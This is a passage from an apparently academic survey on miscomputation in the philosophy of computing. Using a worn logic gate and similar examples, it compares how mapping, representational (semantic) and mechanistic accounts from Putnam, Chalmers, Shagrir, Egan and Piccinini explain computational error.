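Inputs make such reinterpretation harder. Chalmers notes that Putnam did not extend the full theorem to automata with inputs and outputs, because our purposes generally restrict what a physical input or output can stand for. Putnam claimed only that any system with the right relation between inputs and outputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it.

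A mild form of reinterpretation is still available for the worn gate. We can let 5 volts mean 0 and 0 volts mean 1.

| Inputs (volts) | Output of the worn gate (volts) | Reading if 5 volts means 1 | Reading if 5 volts means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| 5, 0 | 5 | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The last column is the truth table for AND. Both readings fit the physics equally well. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, say that labelling the "up" position of a switch 0 is as valid as labelling it 1.

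But swapping the labels does not remove the error. Under the new labels, the gate computed OR when it left the factory and came to compute AND through wear. If it was supposed to compute AND all along, it was faulty in the years before the drift instead of the years after it.

Relabelling also cannot produce every function. Each of the three wires can be labelled in two ways, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to read the gate. These yield eight different functions, including AND and OR, each with either one 1 or three 1s in its output column. XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, has two 1s in its output column, so a gate that ought to compute XOR is wrong under all eight labellings. It would be right only if 5 volts on the output wire could mean 1 in some rows and 0 in others. Putnam's groupings allow this kind of freedom, but engineers would not accept it.

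Other gates narrow the choice further. Suppose the output wire of a new gate is also an input wire of the worn one. The new gate computes AND only if 5 volts means 1 on all its wires, and the worn gate only if 5 volts means 0 on all its wires. 5 volts can't mean both on the shared wire, so no labelling makes both AND gates. An engineer who knows that the two gates should compute the same function can conclude that something is wrong, but she can't tell from the labels which gate to replace.

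Relabelling the voltages also does not change the gate's effects. In the machine with the safety door, 5 volts on the output wire starts the motor, so the worn gate will start it when the operator presses the button with the door open.

### Causal and counterfactual limits

Chalmers's main reply to Putnam was to strengthen the "if" in the definition. The object would have to go to b however it came to be in a, so having gone from a to b once is not enough. The rock fails this test because slightly different weather might have sent it into some other state. It also fails for transitions that belong to the automaton's rules but did not come up between 12:00 and 12:07, since Putnam's mapping assigns no physical states to them.

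These demands are easier to meet than they look. Chalmers showed that an object implements every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock that reliably passes through a series of states and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. He concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. His preferred formalism has inputs and a state made of several components, each of which must correspond to a distinct region of the physical system. Very few objects have the right structure to implement a complicated automaton of this kind.

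The requirement of separate components matters for errors that never reach the output. Chalmers imagines an automaton that receives a number, works out whether it is prime, and outputs 0 either way. Suppose a fault makes such a machine classify 91, which is 7 × 13, as prime. The output is still 0. If the automaton's internal state has no components, any device that has a dial, records its inputs and always outputs 0 implements the same automaton, so the wrong classification makes no difference. If the state has components and each must correspond to a separate part of the machine, misclassifying 91 departs from the program, and an engineer can locate the error.

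Even so, the limits do not make the worn gate's output an error. Whenever its inputs are at 5 and 0 volts, however they got there, the worn gate outputs 5. It therefore satisfies Chalmers's conditions for OR and fails his conditions for AND. On his definition, it implements OR perfectly and does not implement AND at all, even badly. The same holds for any machine that was meant to compute a function f but has broken in a way that leaves it responding regularly to its inputs. Its new responses fit some other function g, which it computes without a mistake.

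Chalmers writes that the transition has to occur in "all (or perhaps most)" situations. If it has to occur in all of them, no real gate implements AND, because every component fails now and then, as von Neumann assumed. If most are enough, a gate that fails once in 100 operations still implements AND, and the failure is a departure from the function it implements. The device's own usual behavior would then set the standard of error. But if a worn gate departed from AND nine times in ten, this standard would count its rare correct outputs as the errors.

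Critics have also asked how many unused inputs a mapping must cover. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, on which every open system implements, over a finite period, the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program. Schweizer reports that Bishop later extended the method to any finite set of alternative inputs specified in advance. Schweizer regards any cut-off in the number of inputs as ad hoc, since real machines handle only finite sets. We still count a six-digit calculator as adding, even though it cannot add a million and a million.

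This is a fair point about addition, which has infinitely many cases. It is weaker for a logic gate, whose table has four rows, all of which the gate can handle. The requirement that a mapping cover every input is definite for the gate, and it implies that the worn gate computes OR.

### When physics and calculation disagree

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, a group of physicists and computer scientists, examined claims that laboratory systems such as slime moulds and soap films compute. Their 2013 paper, *When does a physical system compute?*, defines physical computing as the use of a physical system to find the result of an abstract calculation. Somebody or something has to use the system, by encoding a problem in its physical state and decoding the answer.

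The account centers on a diagram with two routes from a physical starting state, p, to an abstract result. H is the physical process, C is the calculation, and R is the representation, which assigns an abstract state to each physical state.

- On the abstract route, we represent the starting state as R(p) and then calculate C(R(p)).
- On the physical route, we let the system evolve to H(p) and then represent the result as R(H(p)).

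The two routes agree if

d(C(R(p)), R(H(p))) ≤ ε,

where d is a measure of the distance between two abstract results and ε is the tolerance. Once tests have given a user enough confidence that the routes agree, she can take the physical route alone and skip the calculation, which is the point of having a computer.

R maps the gate's inputs of 5 and 0 volts to the pair (1, 0), for which AND gives 0. The new gate outputs 0 volts, which R maps to 0, so the distance is 0. The worn gate outputs 5 volts, which R maps to 1, so the distance is 1 and the results of the two routes do not match under any tolerance below 1.

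Tolerance matters more when results can differ by small amounts. In *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation*, Horsman, Kendon and Stepney (2018) describe seven guests who use a calculator to split a restaurant bill of £93.47 and pay £13.36 each. An exact share would be about £13.353, so their answer is about 0.7 of a penny too high. That is correct if the tolerance is one penny, but an error if it is a tenth of a penny.

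When the routes disagree by too much, what should change depends on the activity. A scientist changes the theory, because the aim is to describe the physical system. An engineer or a computer user changes the physical system, because the aim is to carry out a given calculation. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that travelled faster than light. An unexpected cable connection had led the physicists to misread their apparatus. They had to correct their theory of the apparatus, and nobody attributed the error to the neutrinos.

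If a worn gate described as AND behaves as OR, we could remove the mismatch by changing the description to OR, as a physicist would, or by replacing the gate. Only someone who wants AND has a reason to replace it. In this account, the standard of error is therefore the user's chosen calculation, together with a representation and a tolerance.

It is less clear whether the worn gate is computing. Horsman and colleagues write that when a device's mismatch is too large, we are either re-engineering it or experimenting on it, and "Either way, it is not computing". Taken strictly, this means that the worn gate does not compute AND. It would compute OR on Chalmers's account, but not on theirs, because nobody is encoding and decoding with OR in mind. This would erase the distinction Tucker wanted to preserve between a miscomputing gate and a gate without power. But Horsman and colleagues also accept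 that hardware bugs occur in ordinary computers, and they make a user's confidence in the device central to whether it computes. They could perhaps say that a trusted gate is computing until somebody discovers the fault, although it would be strange if the discovery itself ended the computing.

*Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory* (Fletcher 2018) works out what the theory's inventors could say about miscomputation, which they do not discuss explicitly. A computation can go wrong by giving a result too far from the correct one, by giving a result that the user has no way to decode, or by leaving the physical system in a state to which the user's theory no longer applies, as when a silicon chip overheats. In each case the user's theory of the device is invalid or misapplied.

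Soap films fit this diagnosis well. People often describe a film as computing the shortest network that joins several points, but it can settle into a shape that is merely shorter than similar shapes. Horsman and colleagues call this a bug that results from an oversimplified physical model, not from bad engineering. Nothing in the film needs repair. The diagnosis fits the worn gate less well. The theory that the gate has a threshold of 7.5 volts has become false, but correcting the theory without replacing the gate would not solve the problem.

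Fletcher also objects that nothing objective determines the tolerance or the measure of distance. This is harmless in the restaurant, where the guests can decide what accuracy they want, but it is a bigger problem when the supposed user has no wants. Horsman and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that the centrifugal governor of a steam engine computes, and that the engine it regulates is the user, or at least a proxy for one. A governor that let the engine run at twice the intended speed would presumably be in error. But the engine would run at either speed, and its engineers chose which one was intended.

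Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, warn that the theory risks the same trouble as Putnam's account, because it says too little about which representations are acceptable. Fletcher similarly points out that a person could encode any problem in a rock with sufficiently varied physical states. Horsman and colleagues have a partial answer. They reject any description that people can fit to a system only after seeing its final state, because it predicts nothing. That rule would exclude the reinterpretation of the stuck lamp, and it matters at least as much for error as the tolerance does, because an output cannot turn out to be wrong if we choose how to read it after seeing it.

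### Schweizer's normative account

Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that mappings are everywhere. He thinks we describe a device as computing because the description is useful, and that we project a norm onto the device when we do so. A device cannot break physical laws, which are descriptive, but it can fail to follow the rules of a computation, which are prescriptive. For example, if a chess player who is about to lose throws the opponent's queen out of the window, the queen falls as physics requires, but the players are no longer playing chess.

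Schweizer rejects Chalmers's causal condition. He points out that a person can carry out a simple program with pencil and paper by drawing each step below the last. No drawing causes the next one, yet the page contains a correct run of the program. Similarly, when Schweizer marks proofs in his logic course, he checks whether each line follows the rules and ignores how the student's brain produced it. The proof example is better evidence that error depends on norms than that computation doesn't require causes. A line that doesn't follow is a mistake because the student was trying to write a proof, and the same marks would not be a mistake if spilled ink had made them.

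Schweizer also distinguishes performing a computation on one occasion from fully implementing it. When both inputs are 5 volts, the worn gate outputs 5 volts and so performs AND for that input, even though it would give the wrong output for other inputs. By the same reasoning, the new gate performs OR for that input. A single correct output is therefore very weak evidence of which norm a gate satisfies.

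Schweizer's main example of error is a device that gives the correct sum for 50,000 pairs of numbers and then, because of a hidden mechanical fault, gives some wrong answers for larger ones. He says there is no objective fact about whether the device is computing addition with errors or correctly computing the unusual function that fits all its outputs. As with the stuck gear in Feser's example, this can only be true of what the device should do, because an engineer can establish what it does by inspecting it.

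On Schweizer's view, error is a matter of convention in one respect, because people decide that the device is for adding. But whether its output is the sum does not depend on any decision. Similarly, a legislature could have chosen a different speed limit, but whether a car exceeded the actual limit is a matter of fact. If a data sheet specifies AND, with 5 volts meaning 1, the worn gate's output for inputs of 5 and 0 volts is wrong even if everyone who uses the gate believes the output is right.

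Basing error on convention would be a bigger problem if users could change the norm whenever they liked. Someone who bought an AND gate could avoid ever finding an error by declaring, after each output, that it was the one she wanted. Schweizer's own account explains that people don't do this because they can learn new results from a mapping only if they fix it before seeing the output.

Two people can also apply different norms to the same device. Suppose a technician misreads the data sheet and treats an AND gate as an OR gate. Most people would say that he is mistaken about the gate, not that the gate is in error relative to his norm, which suggests that some projections have more authority than others. Schweizer's account does not explain where that authority comes from. Buechner left the same question open when he asked which user gets to stipulate what a computer computes. A further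 problem is that Schweizer regards talk of purposes in natural selection as another human projection, so on his account a brain that nobody was interpreting would make no computational errors.

### The robust mapping account

Anderson and Piccinini return to the search for an objective mapping in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Their robust mapping account has three conditions:

1. Every value of every variable in the computation has physical states, belonging to parts of the system, that map onto it.
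2. If p₁ and p₂ map onto the computational states s₁ and s₂, the physical transition p₁ → p₂ maps onto s₁ → s₂.
3. Each physical state that maps onto a computational state carries exactly as much information about the course of the computation as that computational state does.

Anderson and Piccinini rely mainly on the condition on information, which they call physical-computational equivalence. In the example of the rock in the sun, the temperatures T and T+2 both map onto 0. An observer can tell from the temperature, but not from the digit alone, whether this is the first 0 or the second. The physical state therefore carries more information than the digit, so the rock does not compute. The reinterpreted lamp fails for the same reason, because its complete physical state reveals which minute it is. According to Kersten's (2026) review, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical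 Signature of Computation*, the book also uses this condition against a construction like Chalmers's clock and dial.

A good logic gate passes, because we learn no more about the computation from the exact voltage on a wire than from the digit. Swapping the labels also seems to meet all three conditions, since it renames the two groups of voltages without changing which voltages belong to each.

Anderson and Piccinini conclude that what a system computes is objective and determinate. Their account improves on Putnam's, and also on that of Chalmers, whose conditions still admit some strange mappings. But the worn gate satisfies all three of their conditions for OR, provided that 5 volts means 1. It has physical states for both digits on every wire, it makes every transition that OR requires, and its exact voltages carry no extra information. It fails the condition on transitions for AND, so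 by these conditions alone it is a flawless OR gate.

Kersten lists miscomputation among the four things that, according to the book, an account of computing should explain, and the book's last chapter relates the robust mapping account back to them. None of the three conditions specifies what a system should compute, so they need an addition to explain miscomputation. The book's stricter category, strong computational descriptions, also requires that an agent be able to use the system for computing. This doesn't supply the missing norm, because an agent could use the worn gate as an OR gate. The book also suggests that other accounts, including semantic and mechanistic ones, can incorporate the robust mapping account. This is more promising, because the functions in a mechanistic account could then supply the norm.

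Commentators have mainly questioned how well the book's mapping and mechanistic accounts combine. Williams (2024), in *It takes two to make a view go right*, objects that the book promises a unified account but provides two complete ones, with mappings for artefacts and mechanisms for brains, and that philosophers have presented these as rival answers to the same questions. Kersten asks whether the mechanistic account has become obsolete. It is still needed to explain error, because the two accounts can answer different questions. A robust mapping establishes that the worn gate now computes OR, and the gate's function, if it has one, would establish that it should compute AND. Calling an output a miscomputation requires both, whether it comes from a gate or a brain.

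## Error when computation requires representation, 1975 to 2025

Semantic accounts of computing require some of a device's states to represent something. They might supply the standard of error that mappings lack, because representations can be false and a miscomputation might be a kind of false representation. Defenders of semantic accounts have written little about this possibility. Shagrir, whose 2022 book defends such an account at length, agrees that computation is normative but leaves miscomputation aside.

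### Fodor's slogan

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the account its slogan in 1975, when he wrote that there is "no computation without representation". Mathematical functions describe the motion of the planets, but few people would say the solar system computes them. An adding machine does compute sums, and on Fodor's view the difference is that its states stand for numbers.

Fodor used representation only to separate things that compute from things that don't. He thought the computation a device performs depends on the form of its symbols, because its parts respond to shapes or voltages, not meanings. A calculator would go through the same steps if its 0s and 1s stood for apples and oranges. On his version, the worn gate may be computing if its voltages represent something, but what they represent doesn't determine whether it computes AND or OR. Shagrir defends the stronger view that content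 also helps determine which computation a device performs.

Some machines seem to compute without representing anything. Michael Rescorla's example is a simple vending machine that takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and changes its internal state according to a table. Shagrir replies that such a machine implements the table but does not compute. On his view, if a fault in its circuit makes it release a drink before receiving the full price, the machine has malfunctioned but not miscomputed. This is a weakness of the account, because an engineer would diagnose the same fault in the same way if the circuit were part of a pocket calculator.

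### One gate, two computations

Shagrir's main argument, which he first published in 2001, uses a gate with three voltage ranges instead of two. Each wire can be low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

| Inputs, in either order | Output | Low and middle count as 0, high as 1 | Low counts as 0, middle and high as 1 |
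|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND under the first grouping and OR under the second. Unlike Putnam's trick with the rock, both groupings meet Chalmers's conditions, because each applies in the same way to all three wires and holds for every possible input.

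Suppose a defect makes the gate output low instead of middle when one input is high and the other is low. If low and middle are the same digit, the output is still 0, which is correct for AND. If middle and high are the same digit, the output is 0 when OR requires 1. A defect that produced high instead of middle would make the output wrong for AND but right for OR. Some defects are errors under both assignments of digits. For example, if two high inputs produced a low output, the gate would give 0 when both AND and OR require 1.

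Unlike the relabelling discussed earlier, regrouping the voltages of the three-range gate can make the change in its behaviour disappear, because two voltages that used to represent different digits now represent the same one. Swapping the names "0" and "1" on the worn gate left the change in that gate's behaviour as large as before.

The choice can have practical consequences. Suppose the inputs come from two smoke detectors, which give low for no smoke, middle for thin smoke and high for thick smoke. The output wire runs to a bell, which rings at middle or high, and to a sprinkler, which opens only at high. If there is thick smoke at one detector and none at the other, the defective gate outputs low. The sprinkler correctly stays shut, but the bell fails to ring.

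Shagrir argues from gates of this kind to the semantic account in four steps:

1. A device can implement several computations at the same time.
2. When we classify devices by what they compute, we may count one of these computations in one setting and a different one in another.
3. The device's own physical properties support all of the computations, so something else must determine which one counts.
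4. What determines it is, at least in part, what the device's states represent.

To support the second step, Shagrir combines the gate with another three-range gate, which computes XOR on the first grouping and OR on the second. On the first grouping, the pair adds two one-digit binary numbers. When both inputs are high, the first gate outputs high and the second outputs middle, which together represent 10, the binary numeral for 2. On the second grouping, the same outputs represent 11, the binary numeral for 3. That would be an error if the device were adding, but it is correct for a pair of OR gates. People who use the device to add would class it with other adders and ignore that it is also a pair of OR gates.

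The fourth step is the controversial one. In Shagrir's example, if low and middle both represent apples and high represents oranges, the gate computes AND. If low represents apples while middle and high represent oranges, it computes OR. The computation depends only on which voltages have the same content, so replacing apples and oranges with red and green would leave it unchanged. In a note to *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), Shagrir accepts that where there is no content, it is truly indeterminate which computation the system performs. For such a gate, there would be no fact about whether a low output in place of a middle one was an error.

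### What determines the grouping

Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst argued separately in 2018 that the complete table with three ranges specifies what the gate computes. On their views, we don't have to choose between AND and OR, which are further descriptions that we add for our own purposes. The defective gate would then have changed its computation even in a building with no bell, where nothing responds differently to low and middle voltages. Shagrir objects that two sensors doing the same job in the same way would count as different computers if one of them distinguished an extra range of voltages. He also points out that scientists explain how a system adds by citing its AND and XOR gates, whether or not those gates have finer structure.

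Piccinini accepts that something outside the gate determines the grouping but denies that it has to be content. He appeals instead to how the gate interacts with the parts around it. This works well for the smoke alarm, because a technician could discover both groupings by applying voltages to the bell and the sprinkler, without knowing that the detectors respond to smoke.

Shagrir answers that the surrounding parts can be ambiguous too. Suppose the output controls a mechanical arm, which makes a large movement when the output is high, a medium movement when it is middle and none when it is low. If only large movements count as movements, the gate computes AND, but if medium ones count as well, it computes OR. Looking at what the arm reaches may not settle the question, because a medium movement might reach small apples and a large one big apples. In 2022 he wrote that nobody had yet shown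 how facts about function could settle every such case without mentioning content. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf have since defended a proposal of this kind in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (2024), appealing where necessary to functions that involve a system's distant surroundings.

A device's states can also be grouped differently by content than by wiring. In another of Shagrir's examples, middle and high represent oranges and low represents apples, but the arm moves only at high. The gate computes OR if its states are grouped by content and AND if they are grouped by their effect on the arm. Shagrir argues that explaining how the device sorts fruit requires treating the gate as OR. With the defect, the gate outputs low when given one high and one low input, so the device makes a sorting error by classifying an orange as an apple. It makes no error in moving the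 arm, which would have stayed still without the defect too.

This is a good argument that the nearest piece of wiring doesn't always set the standard, but a weaker one for content as an alternative to function. If no other part of the device and no user ever treated middle differently from low, it would be hard to explain why middle represents an orange. If a part or user does treat them differently, Piccinini can appeal to that use instead of content.

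### Correct sums and false totals

Even if content determines the grouping, defenders of the semantic account still have to answer Piccinini's point that a machine can miscompute or misrepresent without doing both, as the machine with the safety door did. In another example, water tank A holds 30 litres and tank B holds 40. A sensor in each tank sends a reading to an adder, which displays the total.

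| Condition of the device | Reading for A | Reading for B | Display | Correct sum of the readings? | True total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 30 | 40 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor B reads 10 too high | 30 | 50 | 80 | Yes | No |
| The adder loses 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 | No | No |
| Both faults | 30 | 50 | 70 | No | Yes |

Defining a miscomputation as a false output misclassifies two cases. The adder computes correctly but displays a false total when only the sensor is faulty, and it miscomputes but displays a true total when both parts are faulty.

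The best semantic reply defines a miscomputation as an output that would be false if the inputs were true. It compares the output with what the inputs represent rather than with the tanks themselves. If the readings of 30 and 50 were true, the total would be 80, so a display of 70 would be false. Logicians likewise allow that a valid argument can have a false premise and a false conclusion, and that an invalid one can have a true conclusion by luck. This definition classifies all four rows correctly and still explains error in terms of representation.

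The reply works only if the display represents the total. But after the adder breaks, the display reliably shows 10 less than the sum of the readings. If a state represented whatever it reliably tracked, the display would now represent the total minus 10, and would do so correctly whenever the sensors worked. A defender of the semantic account must therefore explain why the display still represents the total.

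Shagrir's own account also requires a computing system to be a kind of model, whose input-output function mirrors a relation among the things it represents. Adding the readings mirrors pouring the water from both tanks into a third. An adder that always loses 10 doesn't mirror this, so on a strict reading of the condition it isn't computing the total at all, and can't be computing it wrongly. If the condition is only that the adder is supposed to mirror the relation, we still have to explain why it is supposed to.

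### Egan's mathematical content

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Frances Egan summarises her 2025 book, in which she argues that a computational theory describes how causes are organised in a system by specifying a mathematical function. The theory maps physical states to the function's arguments and values. We can then say that the adder's inputs represent two numbers and its output represents their sum. Egan calls these numbers the states' mathematical contents. Her examples from neuroscience include a mechanism in early vision, whose inputs represent light intensity at points in an image and whose outputs represent how quickly the intensity changes across it.

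On Egan's view, any further content, such as litres of water or the edge of an object, is a "gloss", an informal description we add to suit our purposes. We can divide what a system does into accurate runs and mistakes only relative to a gloss. She mentions the state in a frog's brain that flies trigger. We could take it to mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on what we want to explain. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, it makes a mistake on the first two readings but not on the third.

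The sum of 30 and 50 is 80 whatever anyone wants, but the broken adder's display of 70 is an error by that standard only if the adder's function is addition. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, calls the mathematical contents a trivial consequence of describing the system as computing a particular function. A theorist who wanted to describe the broken adder's causal organisation would choose the function x + y − 10, and 70 would then represent the right value. Egan allows for occasional errors, because she accepts that physical systems are noisy and that the functions we ascribe to them are idealisations. An adder that gets one sum in a thousand wrong still computes addition approximately, but a permanent fault changes the causal organisation that the function is meant to describe.

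Shagrir and Egan have argued about whether a device's mathematical content depends on what its states represent in its environment. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir uses the example of a gate that links two pressure sensors to an arm. Like the worn gate, it gives a high output if either input is high. In one arrangement, high voltages represent pressure, and the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. In the other, low voltages represent pressure, and the arm moves only if both sensors are pressed. We explain the arm's movement by OR in the first arrangement and by AND in the second, although the gate is the same. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which mathematical function the gate computes.

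In the Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference between the arrangements is causal. She argues that how the device behaves at each input voltage fully determines what it computes, so we don't have to know what represents what. She is right that the wiring is enough to explain what the arm does, but it doesn't explain what the arm should do. Suppose an installer fits sensors of the wrong type, so that an arm meant to respond to pressure on either side responds only to pressure on both. The causal facts fully explain why the arm stays still when something touches one side, but they would be the same if somebody had wanted that behaviour.

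*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues, against Egan, that representational content is a genuine part of some explanations in neuroscience. If so, whether the brain has made a mistake in those cases would not depend only on how we choose to describe it. We would still need to know what gives a brain state the content that makes it mistaken.

### The functions behind false representations

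The broken adder raises the problem that led Dretske to explain representation in terms of function. In Shagrir's example, a horse in poor light triggers a mental representation of a cow, which is false only if it means "cow" rather than "cow or horse". A state can acquire the function that rules out the broader meaning through learning in Dretske's theory, and through evolution in Ruth Millikan's. Karen Neander made the connection explicit in the title of a 1995 paper, *Misrepresenting & malfunctioning*.

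These philosophers disagree about which functions matter, and therefore about what counts as an error. Millikan looks at how the rest of the animal uses the state. The state helps the frog survive only when there is food in front of it, so the state represents food and is false of a pellet, even though the frog's eyes are working perfectly. Neander looks at what the visual system has the function of responding to. On her view the state represents something small, dark and moving, so a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented it.

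The same approach explains why the display on the water tanks represents the total and not the total minus 10. Engineers built the adder to show the total, and people read it for that purpose. But then the semantic account relies on the adder's function for the standard that makes 70 an error. Shagrir acknowledges that philosophers often define the task of representing in terms of teleological function, meaning what a part is supposed to do.

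Fodor tried to explain false representation without appealing to functions. He proposed that horses trigger the cow representation only because cows do, whereas cows would trigger it even if horses didn't. If this worked, a semantic standard of error could be independent of a teleological one. But it doesn't fit a permanently broken adder. If the sensors work but the adder's sums are always 10 too low, a total of 80 litres produces a display of 70, and a total of 70 litres never does. The error can't depend on a correct connection that no longer exists, unless we appeal to the adder's past.

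Function also depends to some extent on representation. Piccinini holds that a computing mechanism's function is to compute a mathematical function, which he describes without reference to content. Shagrir asks why this should be the right description for the visual system. Detecting the edges of objects helps an animal survive, and the mathematics seems to matter only because it helps the animal detect them. If he is right, we have to say what the system's states represent to specify its function correctly.

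It therefore seems that content helps to specify which output would be correct, and function explains why the device ought to produce it. A semantic standard probably depends on some kind of purpose or function. Even people who stipulate that 5 volts means "door shut" do so because they intend to use the wire in a certain way.

### Mental disorders as miscomputations

Computational psychiatry, which uses models of the brain's computations to study mental disorders, is a practical test of these ideas. Colombo (2019), in *(Mis)computation in Computational Psychiatry*, argued that the field's notions of miscomputation should be grounded in the semantic account, not the mechanistic one. The reason given in an earlier conference abstract, *Miscomputation in Computational Psychiatry*, is that an adequate explanation has to describe in semantic terms how a system interacts with its environment,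 and the mechanistic account doesn't use semantics.

One of Colombo's cases concerns prediction errors, which are differences between what a brain expects and what it receives. Researchers have reported that the signals for these differences vary in size between people with schizophrenia and healthy people. An invented example shows why size alone may not reveal a miscomputation. Two learners expect a reward of 4 and receive 6, so the difference is 2. Each raises its expectation by a quarter of the difference its brain signals. The first learner's brain signals 2, so its new expectation is 4.5. The second learner's brain signals 4, so its new expectation is 5. The second learner adapts faster if rewards have risen to 6, but overreacts if the average is still 4 and the 6 was luck. We can't tell which learner is doing better without knowing what the signal represents and what the surroundings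 are like.

Dewhurst suggests that many such cases involve no miscomputation. He draws on Justin Garson's idea of a developmental mismatch, in which a system that works well is in the wrong environment. Garson's example is a child who becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home. The aggression becomes harmful once the child moves somewhere safe, where a doctor may diagnose conduct disorder. Dewhurst compares this to a design error, because the brain performs adequately but developed for different conditions. He treats Alzheimer's disease differently, as physical damage that may change how the brain computes. Even then he denies that the brain miscomputes, because he thinks a damaged system correctly computes something else.

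The idea of a mismatch fits Colombo's argument better than Dewhurst's reply suggests. Suppose the child has learned to expect a blow whenever an adult shouts. In the new home, an adult shouts and no blow comes. The child's brain may have taken the same steps as before, but the expectation is now false. This resembles the tanks with the faulty sensor, where a correct computation led to a false total. Dewhurst can say that the computation was correct, and Colombo can say that we need to mention content and environment to describe what went wrong.

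Colombo has since changed the emphasis of his argument. His 2020 version describes miscomputation in psychiatry as relative to interests and perspectives, though not arbitrary, and says that experiments can test claims about it. This is closer to Egan's view that mistakes exist only relative to a gloss. It also helps explain how a clinician and an evolutionary biologist could disagree about the same child, since the clinician is interested in how the child copes now and the biologist in what the behaviour was for.

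Whether a particular disorder is a mismatch or a malfunction is partly an empirical question. To show that the unusual signals in schizophrenia result from a mismatch, researchers would have to identify an environment that those signals suit and show that the patients' brains developed or evolved to deal with it. Dewhurst says only that some of these cases might have such an explanation.

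## Error as the malfunction of a mechanism, 2007 to 2021

Semantic accounts seem to need functions to explain why a broken adder's display is wrong. Piccinini's mechanistic account starts from functions and does not appeal to representation. On this account, the worn gate's output is wrong because the gate's function is to compute AND and it fails to do so, much as a diseased heart fails to pump blood. Whether this explains the error depends on what gives the gate that function.

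### Mechanisms, vehicles and rules

Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation* traces the account to Piccinini's doctoral dissertation of 2003. A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose activities together explain something the whole can do. Piccinini divides a calculator into processors, memory units, and input and output devices, then divides these into registers and circuits, and those into logic gates. Computational explanation stops at the gates, since an engineer explains how a gate works in terms of currents and transistors, not smaller computations.

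Many mechanisms aren't for anything. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, gives the example of the water cycle, which works differently when the oceans warm but doesn't fail. A heart that pumps at random intervals does fail, because hearts have a teleological function. According to Piccinini, a computing system is also a mechanism with a teleological function, which is to compute.

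In 2007 Piccinini described computing as the processing of strings of digits. His 2015 book, *Physical Computation*, widened this to the processing of "vehicles", which are variables or their values, so that the account also covered machines that work with continuous quantities. The system must process its vehicles according to a rule. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, explains that a rule is any mapping from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs, and that nothing in the system has to represent it. A rotating lawn sprinkler follows a rule in this sense, because the water pressure and the nozzle's position determine the jet.

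Piccinini also requires medium independence, which means that the rule depends only on how the vehicles vary, not on what they are made of. Coelho Mollo explains the idea by comparing tools. A tool for scratching sapphires has to contain diamond, while a corkscrew can be metal, plastic or wood as long as it is rigid enough to pull out a cork. A computer can be made of anything with enough distinguishable states that can affect one another in the right way. Even beer tins would do, with a tin in a certain place as one digit and an empty place as the other. Digestion is not medium independent, because breaking down food takes particular chemicals.

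This requirement also limits what counts as a miscomputation. A gate that runs hot has not made a computational error if its outputs are still the right digits. In a circuit made of water pipes, with full and empty pipes as the digits, a valve that should open only when two pipes are full would make the same error as the worn gate if it wore until one full pipe was enough to open it.

Maley argues that the requirement leads to a dilemma. A physical device can respond to 4.5 to 5.5 volts but not to "high" in the abstract, so something has to connect the two. A calculator's designer makes that connection, but a brain has no designer. Maley concludes that the account either counts too many things as computers or can count a brain as one only by assuming in advance that it computes. Rescorla, in *Physical Computation*, a review of Piccinini's book, objects that descriptions that ignore the medium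 suit computer science but have no significant role in current theories of perception or movement. These objections barely affect the account of the gate, because its data sheet lists the voltage ranges, but they make it less certain that a brain's mistakes are departures from a rule that silicon could follow equally well.

### An error without a false representation

Piccinini defined miscomputation in 2007 by comparing two outputs. A mechanism m miscomputes on an input i if m is computing a function f, f(i) = o₁, and m outputs o₂, where

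o₂ ≠ o₁.

For the worn gate, f is AND, i is the pair (1, 0), o₁ is 0 and o₂ is 1.

The gate now behaves as an OR gate for every input, so it could never meet this definition if "is computing f" described only its present behaviour. The definition works only if the gate can count as computing AND on the grounds that computing AND is its function. Tucker objects that an explanation of miscomputation also has to establish what the system computes while it malfunctions.

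The 2015 book has a stricter definition, which Dewhurst quotes. A system miscomputes unless it follows every step of the procedure it should follow, up to the correct output. Suppose a signal passes through two NOT gates in a row, and both are broken and pass on whatever they receive. An input of 0 should become 1 and then 0 again. Instead it stays 0 throughout, so the final output is right but the step before it is wrong. Each gate miscomputes under both definitions, but the pair miscomputes only under the 2015 one.

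Neither definition mentions truth or meaning. Piccinini uses the example of a sorter, which can work correctly or incorrectly whether or not it represents anything. A sorter whose function is to put letters in alphabetical order has miscomputed if it turns CAB into ACB, even if the letters are meaningless. On this account, the faulty vending machine that Shagrir excluded has miscomputed too.

Piccinini's list of five kinds of miscomputation also includes some mistakes by designers, programmers and users. Every part of the machine may be working in those cases, so malfunction explains only some of what he calls miscomputation.

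### What three theories of function imply about the worn gate

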